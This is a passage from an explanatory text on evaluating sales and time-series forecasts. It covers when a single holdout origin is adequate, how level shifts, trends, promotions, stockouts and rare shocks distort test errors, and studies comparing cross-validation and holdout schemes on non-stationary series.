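This weakens the original finding at Elche, whose two tests covered different periods. Monahan and da Silva ran their own comparison there, using a European database's version of the record, and found no reversal at any of the seven lead times. The station was among the 10% whose rankings changed least. When they repeated the rolling test, XGBoost's skill at one day ahead was +0.128, not −0.192. It became negative (−0.148) when they applied a quality filter that removed more days, similar to the one in the original study. Even then, SARIMA did not come out ahead as it had originally. Across 30 versions of the refit calendar, the choice of day explained 88.5% of the variation in XGBoost's one-day skill. None of the differences between the three models at that lead time was statistically significant.

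### When one origin is enough

A rolling origin is most useful for a single series that someone will forecast repeatedly. A fixed origin loses little in three situations.

A fixed-origin test on many series with different end dates, as in the M3 and M4 competitions, covers many origins, although each series contributes only one.

In a competition with a secret test block, entrants in a rolling test would need the actual values up to each new origin. The organisers would have to release the data in stages, with a deadline for each, or run every entrant's program themselves.

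A fixed origin also suits a forecast that the user makes once and cannot revise. The test should start from the same point in the year as the real forecast. The heater shop orders for six months at a time, so what it learns in July or August can't change an order it placed in June. Origins in those months would add errors from forecasts the shop never makes. But its data do include two relevant origins, December of year 1 and June of year 2.

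| Origin | Months forecast | MAE of the naive forecast | MAE of the seasonal naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December, year 1 | January to June | 24.3 | 5.8 |
| June, year 2 | July to December | 29.3 | 7.3 |

The seasonal naive forecast is the most accurate from both origins, so the shop would choose it either way. The 5.8 is more relevant to the order the shop has to place now, at the end of December, because it covers the same months of the year as that order.

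## What can a holdout tell about demand that keeps changing?

The heater shop preferred the December origin because its test covered the same months of the year as the next order. Matching the months does not help if customers have changed since the test period.

Statisticians call a series non-stationary if its behaviour depends on the date. Hewamalage and colleagues list seasonal patterns, trends, changing variability and structural breaks, which are sudden changes that often shift the level of the series. Promotions, empty shelves and rare events like the lockdowns of 2020 also complicate demand records.

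A fixed-origin test shows different things about a change in demand depending on when the change happens. If demand changes before the origin, the model has some data from the new conditions, and the test measures how well the model uses that data. If demand changes during the test period, every forecast was made before the change, so the errors mostly measure its size. A change after the last observation has no effect on the test.

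### A lasting rise in week 109

Suppose a shop sells 100 units of a product every week through week 108 and 130 every week from week 109 to week 120. It compares two forecasts, the average of the last four weeks and the average of all weeks up to the origin. Each forecast uses its average for every future week.

| Weeks withheld | Origin | 4-week average | MAE | All-history average | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
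| 8 | week 112 | 130 | 0 | 101.1 | 28.9 |
| 10 | week 110 | 115 | 15 | 100.5 | 29.5 |
| 12 | week 108 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| 16 | week 104 | 100 | 22.5 | 100 | 22.5 |
| 24 | week 96 | 100 | 15 | 100 | 15 |

With eight weeks withheld, the last four visible weeks are all at the new level, so the short average is exactly right. With 12 or more withheld, the visible data stop before the rise and the two forecasts tie. Their MAE falls from 30 to 15 as the test lengthens from 12 weeks to 24, but only because the longer test includes more weeks from before the rise. In the 24-week test, both forecasts are exactly right for the first 12 weeks and 30 units too low for the last 12.

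The eight-week test seems to settle the choice. From week 120, the short average forecasts 130 and the long one 103.

| Demand after week 120 | Error of the 4-week average | Error of the all-history average |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 130 | 0 | 27 |
| Returns to 100 | 30 | 3 |

If p is the probability that the rise lasts, the expected absolute errors are 30(1 − p) for the short average and 27p + 3(1 − p) for the long one. These are equal at p = 0.5, so the shop should use the short average if it thinks the rise is more likely than not to last. The test result of 0 against 28.9 does not depend on p, because the record ends before anyone knows whether the rise will last.

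The shop therefore must estimate p from something other than this series. If a competitor has closed, the extra customers will probably stay, but if they came because a popular video mentioned the product, they may not. The shop can also check how long earlier rises lasted for its other products. If it has no idea, it can average the two forecasts and order 116.5 units, which would be wrong by 13.5 or 16.5 instead of risking an error of 30.

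A rolling origin adds some information. If the shop forecasts one week ahead from every origin between weeks 104 and 119, the short average has an MAE of 4.7 and the long one 21.4. The errors after week 108 also show how fast each method recovers. The short average is right again after four weeks at the new level. The long average is still 27 units too low after 12 weeks, and demand would have to stay at 130 for 108 weeks before its error fell from 30 units to 15. However, all 16 origins cover the same rise, so they give no further evidence on whether rises tend to last.

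### Trends, seasons and promotions

A trend that starts, stops or changes slope causes errors that increase with lead time. If demand begins to grow by 2 units a month, a flat forecast misses by 2h at lead time h, which gives an MAE of 13 over 12 months. When the growth starts long before the origin, a model with a trend term can estimate it, and its MAE will be up to 13 units lower than the flat forecast's. When the growth starts at the origin, both models forecast no growth and miss by an average of 13. If growth that began long before the origin stops on the last day of the test, the trend model will have the lower test error but will overshoot by an average of 13 units over the next year, while the flat forecast will be right.

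Some machine learning models have an additional problem with trends. Hewamalage and colleagues show that models fitted to raw past values can hardly forecast outside the range they were trained on. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which predicts an average of past values, so its forecast can't exceed the highest value in its training data. A holdout won't reveal this weakness if sales in the test period stay within the old range. Forecasters usually avoid the problem by differencing, which means forecasting the change from one period to the next and adding the changes to the last known value.

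A change in the seasonal pattern takes longer to detect than a change in level, because each calendar month comes only once a year. Suppose a shop sells 160 units every December and 120 in every other month, until one year the peak comes in February instead. If that year is the test period, the seasonal naive forecast is 40 too low in February and 40 too high in December, so its MAE is 6.7 even though its total for the year is exactly right. If the peak moved the year before the test period and stayed in February, the forecast already includes the new pattern and its error is zero. After only one February peak, the shop can't tell whether customers have changed their habits or the year was unusual. Averaging the old and new patterns would limit the error to 20 in each of the two months, whichever pattern the next year follows.

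Promotions differ from the other changes because the company causes them. If the last four weeks before the origin include a one-week promotion that raised sales from 100 to 180, the 4-week average becomes 120, which is 20 too high for every ordinary week that follows. The forecaster can avoid this error by giving the model a variable that marks promotional weeks. *Forecasting competitions*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, recommends including promotions and similar influences in the test data if the company expects to use them in its real forecasts.

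Even when a model includes a variable for promotions, its test error depends on how many promotional weeks fall in the test period. If its MAE is 5 in ordinary weeks and 40 in promotional ones, an eight-week test with one promotional week gives an MAE of 9.4. A company that plans two promotional weeks in the next eight should expect an MAE of 13.8. It can calculate this in advance by measuring the MAE separately for each kind of week and weighting the two by the number of each it plans.

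### Sales that hide demand

When a shop runs out of stock, its sales records understate demand. Suppose customers want 100 units a week, but the shop has only 80 to sell in each of the four weeks before the origin. It records sales of 80, so the 4-week average forecasts 80. If the shop restocks fully at the origin, the test reveals the problem by showing an error of 20. If the shop still stocks only 80 units a week throughout the test period, recorded sales remain at 80 and the forecast gets an MAE of zero, while a correct forecast of 100 would get an MAE of 20. A shop that trusts this result will order 80 units again, and the next test will look just as good. If shortages begin only after the test, sales will fall below a good forecast, and the shop may wrongly conclude that its model no longer works.

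Leaving out the weeks when the shop sold out can make the bias worse, because shops tend to sell out when demand is high. For example, if weekly demand for a product alternates between 80 and 120 units and the shop stocks 100 each week, recorded sales alternate between 80 and 100. Sales average 90, while demand averages 100. Dropping the sold-out weeks leaves only the weeks with sales of 80, so the average is 20 too low instead of 10.

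If the shop records when the shelf was empty, it can estimate the sales it missed. For example, if it is open six days a week and sold its 100 units in five days, it can estimate that customers would have bought 120 in the full week. The forecaster can then fit and score the models on these estimates, as long as the report says that some of the "actual" values are estimates.

### Rare shocks

A shock such as a lockdown can distort two tests in a row. For example, a restaurant might serve 1,000 meals a week in normal times but have served 200 a week for eight weeks in spring 2020. A seasonal naive forecast would have zero error in a test on 2019. The forecast for 2020, made at the end of 2019, is too high by 800 meals in each of the eight weeks, so its MAE for the year is 123. If business returns to normal in 2021, the forecast for that year repeats the lockdown weeks and is too low by the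 same amount, so its MAE is also 123.

At the end of 2020, the restaurant can replace the lockdown weeks with the figures from 2019 before it forecasts 2021. This doesn't leak future data, because the restaurant uses only what it knew at the time, including its judgement that another lockdown was unlikely.

It is harder to decide whether to keep such weeks in the test period. *Forecasting competitions* recommends keeping outliers and invalid periods in the test data if they also occur in day-to-day data. It also advises looking at the forecasts that went badly wrong, since two methods can have similar average errors even if one fails badly in certain circumstances. The restaurant could report its error both with and without the lockdown weeks. The error without them is relevant to planning an ordinary week, and the difference between the two figures shows how much one bad spring can raise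 the error.

### How close do estimated errors come to later ones?

Bergmeir and Benítez compared estimated errors with the errors that followed, but only on stationary series. Later studies have also made this comparison on changing series.

In 2020, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič compared 11 methods of estimating forecast error, including a single holdout, several forms of cross-validation and a repeated holdout with ten random origins. They used 174 real series from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology. Each series had at least 500 values, and many were hourly or daily. A statistical test classed 97 of them as stationary and 77 as non-stationary. The researchers used the first 70% of each series to estimate the errors of three models and the last 30% to measure the actual errors, always forecasting one step ahead.

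On the stationary series, blocked cross-validation gave the most accurate estimates on average, which agrees with the evidence that cross-validation is valid when a series doesn't change. On the non-stationary series, the repeated holdout did best, blocked cross-validation came second, and shuffled cross-validation did worst. The repeated holdout was more accurate than the single holdout in both groups. Most methods overestimated the later error, but shuffled cross-validation tended to underestimate it.

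These are average rankings, and the order varied widely between series. Blocked cross-validation was best on more of the 174 series than any other method. Repeating the holdout is therefore a reasonable default for changing series, though it isn't the best choice for every one.

Hewamalage and colleagues criticize the study for testing a rule-based regression, a random forest and a regularised linear model without any step to deal with non-stationary data. A random forest that can't follow a trend will forecast poorly however the forecaster estimates its error, and an accurate estimate of a bad model's error has limited value. They also argue that the best way to estimate error depends on the kind of change. A forecaster can remove a regular trend or seasonal pattern first and cross-validate the model on what remains. If the series is changing gradually, a validation block at the end is more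 suitable, because the latest data may already reflect the change. The study does not separate these cases, so it can't show which method is best for a model that handles trends properly.

#### Results by type of change

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, separated them using simulated data. Each value in a series depended on up to five earlier values plus a random shock, and one property of the series changed over time, such as its average level or the strength of its link to past values. The study used 1,000 series of 10,000 values for each type of change. It estimated a model's error from the first 80% of each series and measured the actual error on the last 20%.

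Schnaubelt measured a model's error as the share of the variation in the data that it failed to predict. The table gives the typical gap between the estimated and actual error of a linear regression, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the mean squared gap that Schnaubelt reports. Both schemes with ten origins test only on data from after each origin.

| What changed | Last 10% only | Shuffled cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Ten origins, each scored on all later data | Ten origins, each scored on the next block |
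|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Level, in many small jumps | 10.4 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| Level, drifting at random | 9.9 | 15.2 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| Link to past values, weakening steadily | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Link to past values, in jumps | 8.5 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| Link to past values, in cycles | 7.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
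| Size of the random shocks, shrinking | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

When the level changed, shuffled cross-validation was by far the worst, underestimating the later error by about 10 points on average. Blocked cross-validation did as well as the single last block and about as well as the better of the two ten-origin schemes. When the link to past values weakened or jumped, the methods that kept the data in order were more accurate than either kind of cross-validation, and the single last block was the most accurate for jumps. When the link changed in cycles, cross-validation was more accurate because conditions from early in the series came back.

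Schnaubelt explains these results with an approximation for the simplest model, in which each value is φ times the previous one plus a shock. Leaving out a term for curvature, the share of variation that a fitted model can predict is roughly

R² ≈ φ(v)² − [ φ(v) − φ(t) ]² − [ 1 − φ(t)² ] / n

Here φ(v) is the link at the time of the forecasts, φ(t) is the link in the middle of the training data, and n is the number of training values. The first term is the most that anyone could predict. The second is the loss from training on outdated conditions, and the third is the loss from having limited data. If φ has fallen from 0.8 to 0.7, the second term is 0.01, which is as much as the model would lose by having only 36 training values. Cross-validation keeps n large but trains on data further from the test block. Using a late test block instead keeps the training data closer to the forecasts, though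 it leaves fewer training values.

The best method depends on how fast the series changes and how long it is. Schnaubelt varied the speed in series of 10,000 values where the link weakened steadily. When it weakened by less than about 6% over the whole series, all the methods except the single last block were about equally accurate. Between 6% and 18%, the schemes with several origins were best, and above 18% the single last block, the final 10% of the series, was best. But in series of fewer than about 2,000 values, with a 10% weakening, blocked cross-validation was among the most accurate. The shortest series tested had 250 values, so these thresholds can't be applied directly to a company with 60 months of sales.

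Schnaubelt also tested the validation methods on daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2015. The models predicted whether a stock would do better than the median stock that day. Every method underestimated how often the models would later be wrong. Shuffled cross-validation was too optimistic by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 0.2 for ten origins scored on all later data. These differences are small, but models for this task typically reach only about 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

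#### A case where old data stayed useful

Doll, Liesch and colleagues (2026), in *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction*, reached a different conclusion about non-stationary series. They used weekly groundwater levels from 100 wells in Brandenburg, Germany, over about 30 years. Half of the series were stationary. They withheld the last 20% of each series and used the rest to estimate the errors of two neural networks, with five-fold blocked cross-validation, a holdout repeated five times, and a single holdout. The table gives the median gap between the estimated and actual RMSE, in metres.

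| Series | Network | Blocked cross-validation | Repeated holdout | Single holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Convolutional | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Stationary | LSTM | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Non-stationary | Convolutional | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Non-stationary | LSTM | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Doll and colleagues conclude that blocked cross-validation gave the best estimates for both stationary and non-stationary series. For the non-stationary series, this conclusion is based mostly on the LSTM results, because the medians for the convolutional network are the same to two decimal places. The single holdout was the least reliable overall. At one well, the water level rose until the mid-1990s, fell until 2008 and then rose again. The single validation block covered only a few years of this history, and its estimate was off by 0.19 metres, compared with 0.03 for cross-validation.

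Unlike the models in the 2020 study, their networks used the previous 52 weeks of weather as inputs and no past groundwater levels. The water level changed a great deal over 30 years, but its response to rain and temperature may have changed much less. If so, a block from 1995 is still useful for estimating the error in 2018. Similarly, a model that predicts sales from prices, holidays and weather may keep working after the level of sales changes, provided that customers still respond to those things in the same way. In that case, there is good reason to test it on old data. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a model that extrapolates past sales.

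### How quickly does a fitted model go out of date?

In a fixed-origin test, the forecaster uses a model on the day they fit it, but companies often keep using the same fitted model for months. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured how much accuracy retailers lose by refitting less often. The study used 28,298 daily sales series from the M5 competition and 15,053 weekly series from the VN1 competition, which covers online sellers. Zanotti tested ten machine learning methods, eight of them on both data sets, and fitted each one to all the series in a data set at once.

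The test period was the last year of each data set. The origin moved forward one day or one week at a time, and the models forecast 28 days or 13 weeks ahead. Zanotti compared ten refitting schedules, from every week to not at all during the year. Because the origin kept moving, even a model with old parameters forecast from recent sales, so the experiment measures the effect of old parameters but not of old data.

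On the M5 data, the error of every method except CatBoost, which is based on decision trees, hardly changed with how often the models were refitted. Even with no refitting for a year, it rose by less than 5%. On the VN1 data, refitting less often sometimes lowered the error. Forecasts of a range of possible sales, which shops use to set safety stocks, were more sensitive, and their error on the M5 data rose by up to about 6%. Refitting once a month instead of once a week cut computing time by about 75% in many cases.

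Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, repeated the exercise with averages of two to five of these models. After a year without refitting, combinations of the fastest models lost less than 2% in accuracy on the M5 data and less than 3% on VN1, while combinations of the most accurate models lost almost no accuracy.

Models fitted to one series at a time may go out of date faster. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, also tested exponential smoothing with separate parameters for every M5 product, and the method's errors grew steadily as the time between refits increased. Zanotti attributes the difference to the global models learning from many series, which makes them less sensitive to changes in any one. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) found that less frequent updates did not harm exponential smoothing, so the evidence on this method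 is mixed. The company with 60 months of sales can refit such a model in seconds, so it has little reason to risk refitting less often.

These results apply to fairly stable demand. Zanotti assumes that the sales patterns had no significant trends or drift, and says this stability is why old models continued to work. An average over thousands of products also hides a sudden change in a few of them. The results therefore don't show how a model would perform after a rise like the one in week 109.

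Refitting may not be the main issue in that situation. How fast a forecast adapts depends on how much weight the method gives to recent data, and refitting helps only if it changes that weight. The 4-week average has no parameters to refit, yet it recovers far sooner than the all-history average because it uses only recent sales.

### A break that has not happened yet

Moving the split can't help if demand changes after the last observation. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that no validation scheme will reveal a sudden break that comes then, and that even a rolling origin would grossly underestimate the error. Gradual change can also lead to underestimates. In Schnaubelt's simulations where the link to past values steadily weakened, the series kept getting harder to predict, so all eight validation methods underestimated the later error. For the linear regression, the estimate from holding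 out the last 10% was 0.8 percentage points too low, and the estimate from shuffled cross-validation was 3.2 points too low.

The shop can still measure how a break would affect its forecast errors by adding one to its own data. Suppose it takes the 108 weeks at 100 units, adds 30 to the weeks that follow, and forecasts one week ahead throughout. If the rise lasts 12 weeks, the errors total 75 units for the short average and 343 for the long average. If the rise lasts four weeks and demand then returns to 100, the totals over eight weeks are 150 and 123, so the long average is better. The shop can use these figures to see how each method responds to a rise of a given length, but it has to judge how likely each length is.

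A forecaster can also watch for a break once the forecasts are in use. Zanotti suggests refitting models only when their errors exceed a threshold, but does not test the idea. Larger changes show up sooner. If a model's weekly errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 units, a lasting shift of 30 units stands out in the first week. A shift of 5 units is much harder to see, because the average of k weekly errors has a standard deviation of 10/√k, and the shift reaches twice that size only after 16 weeks.
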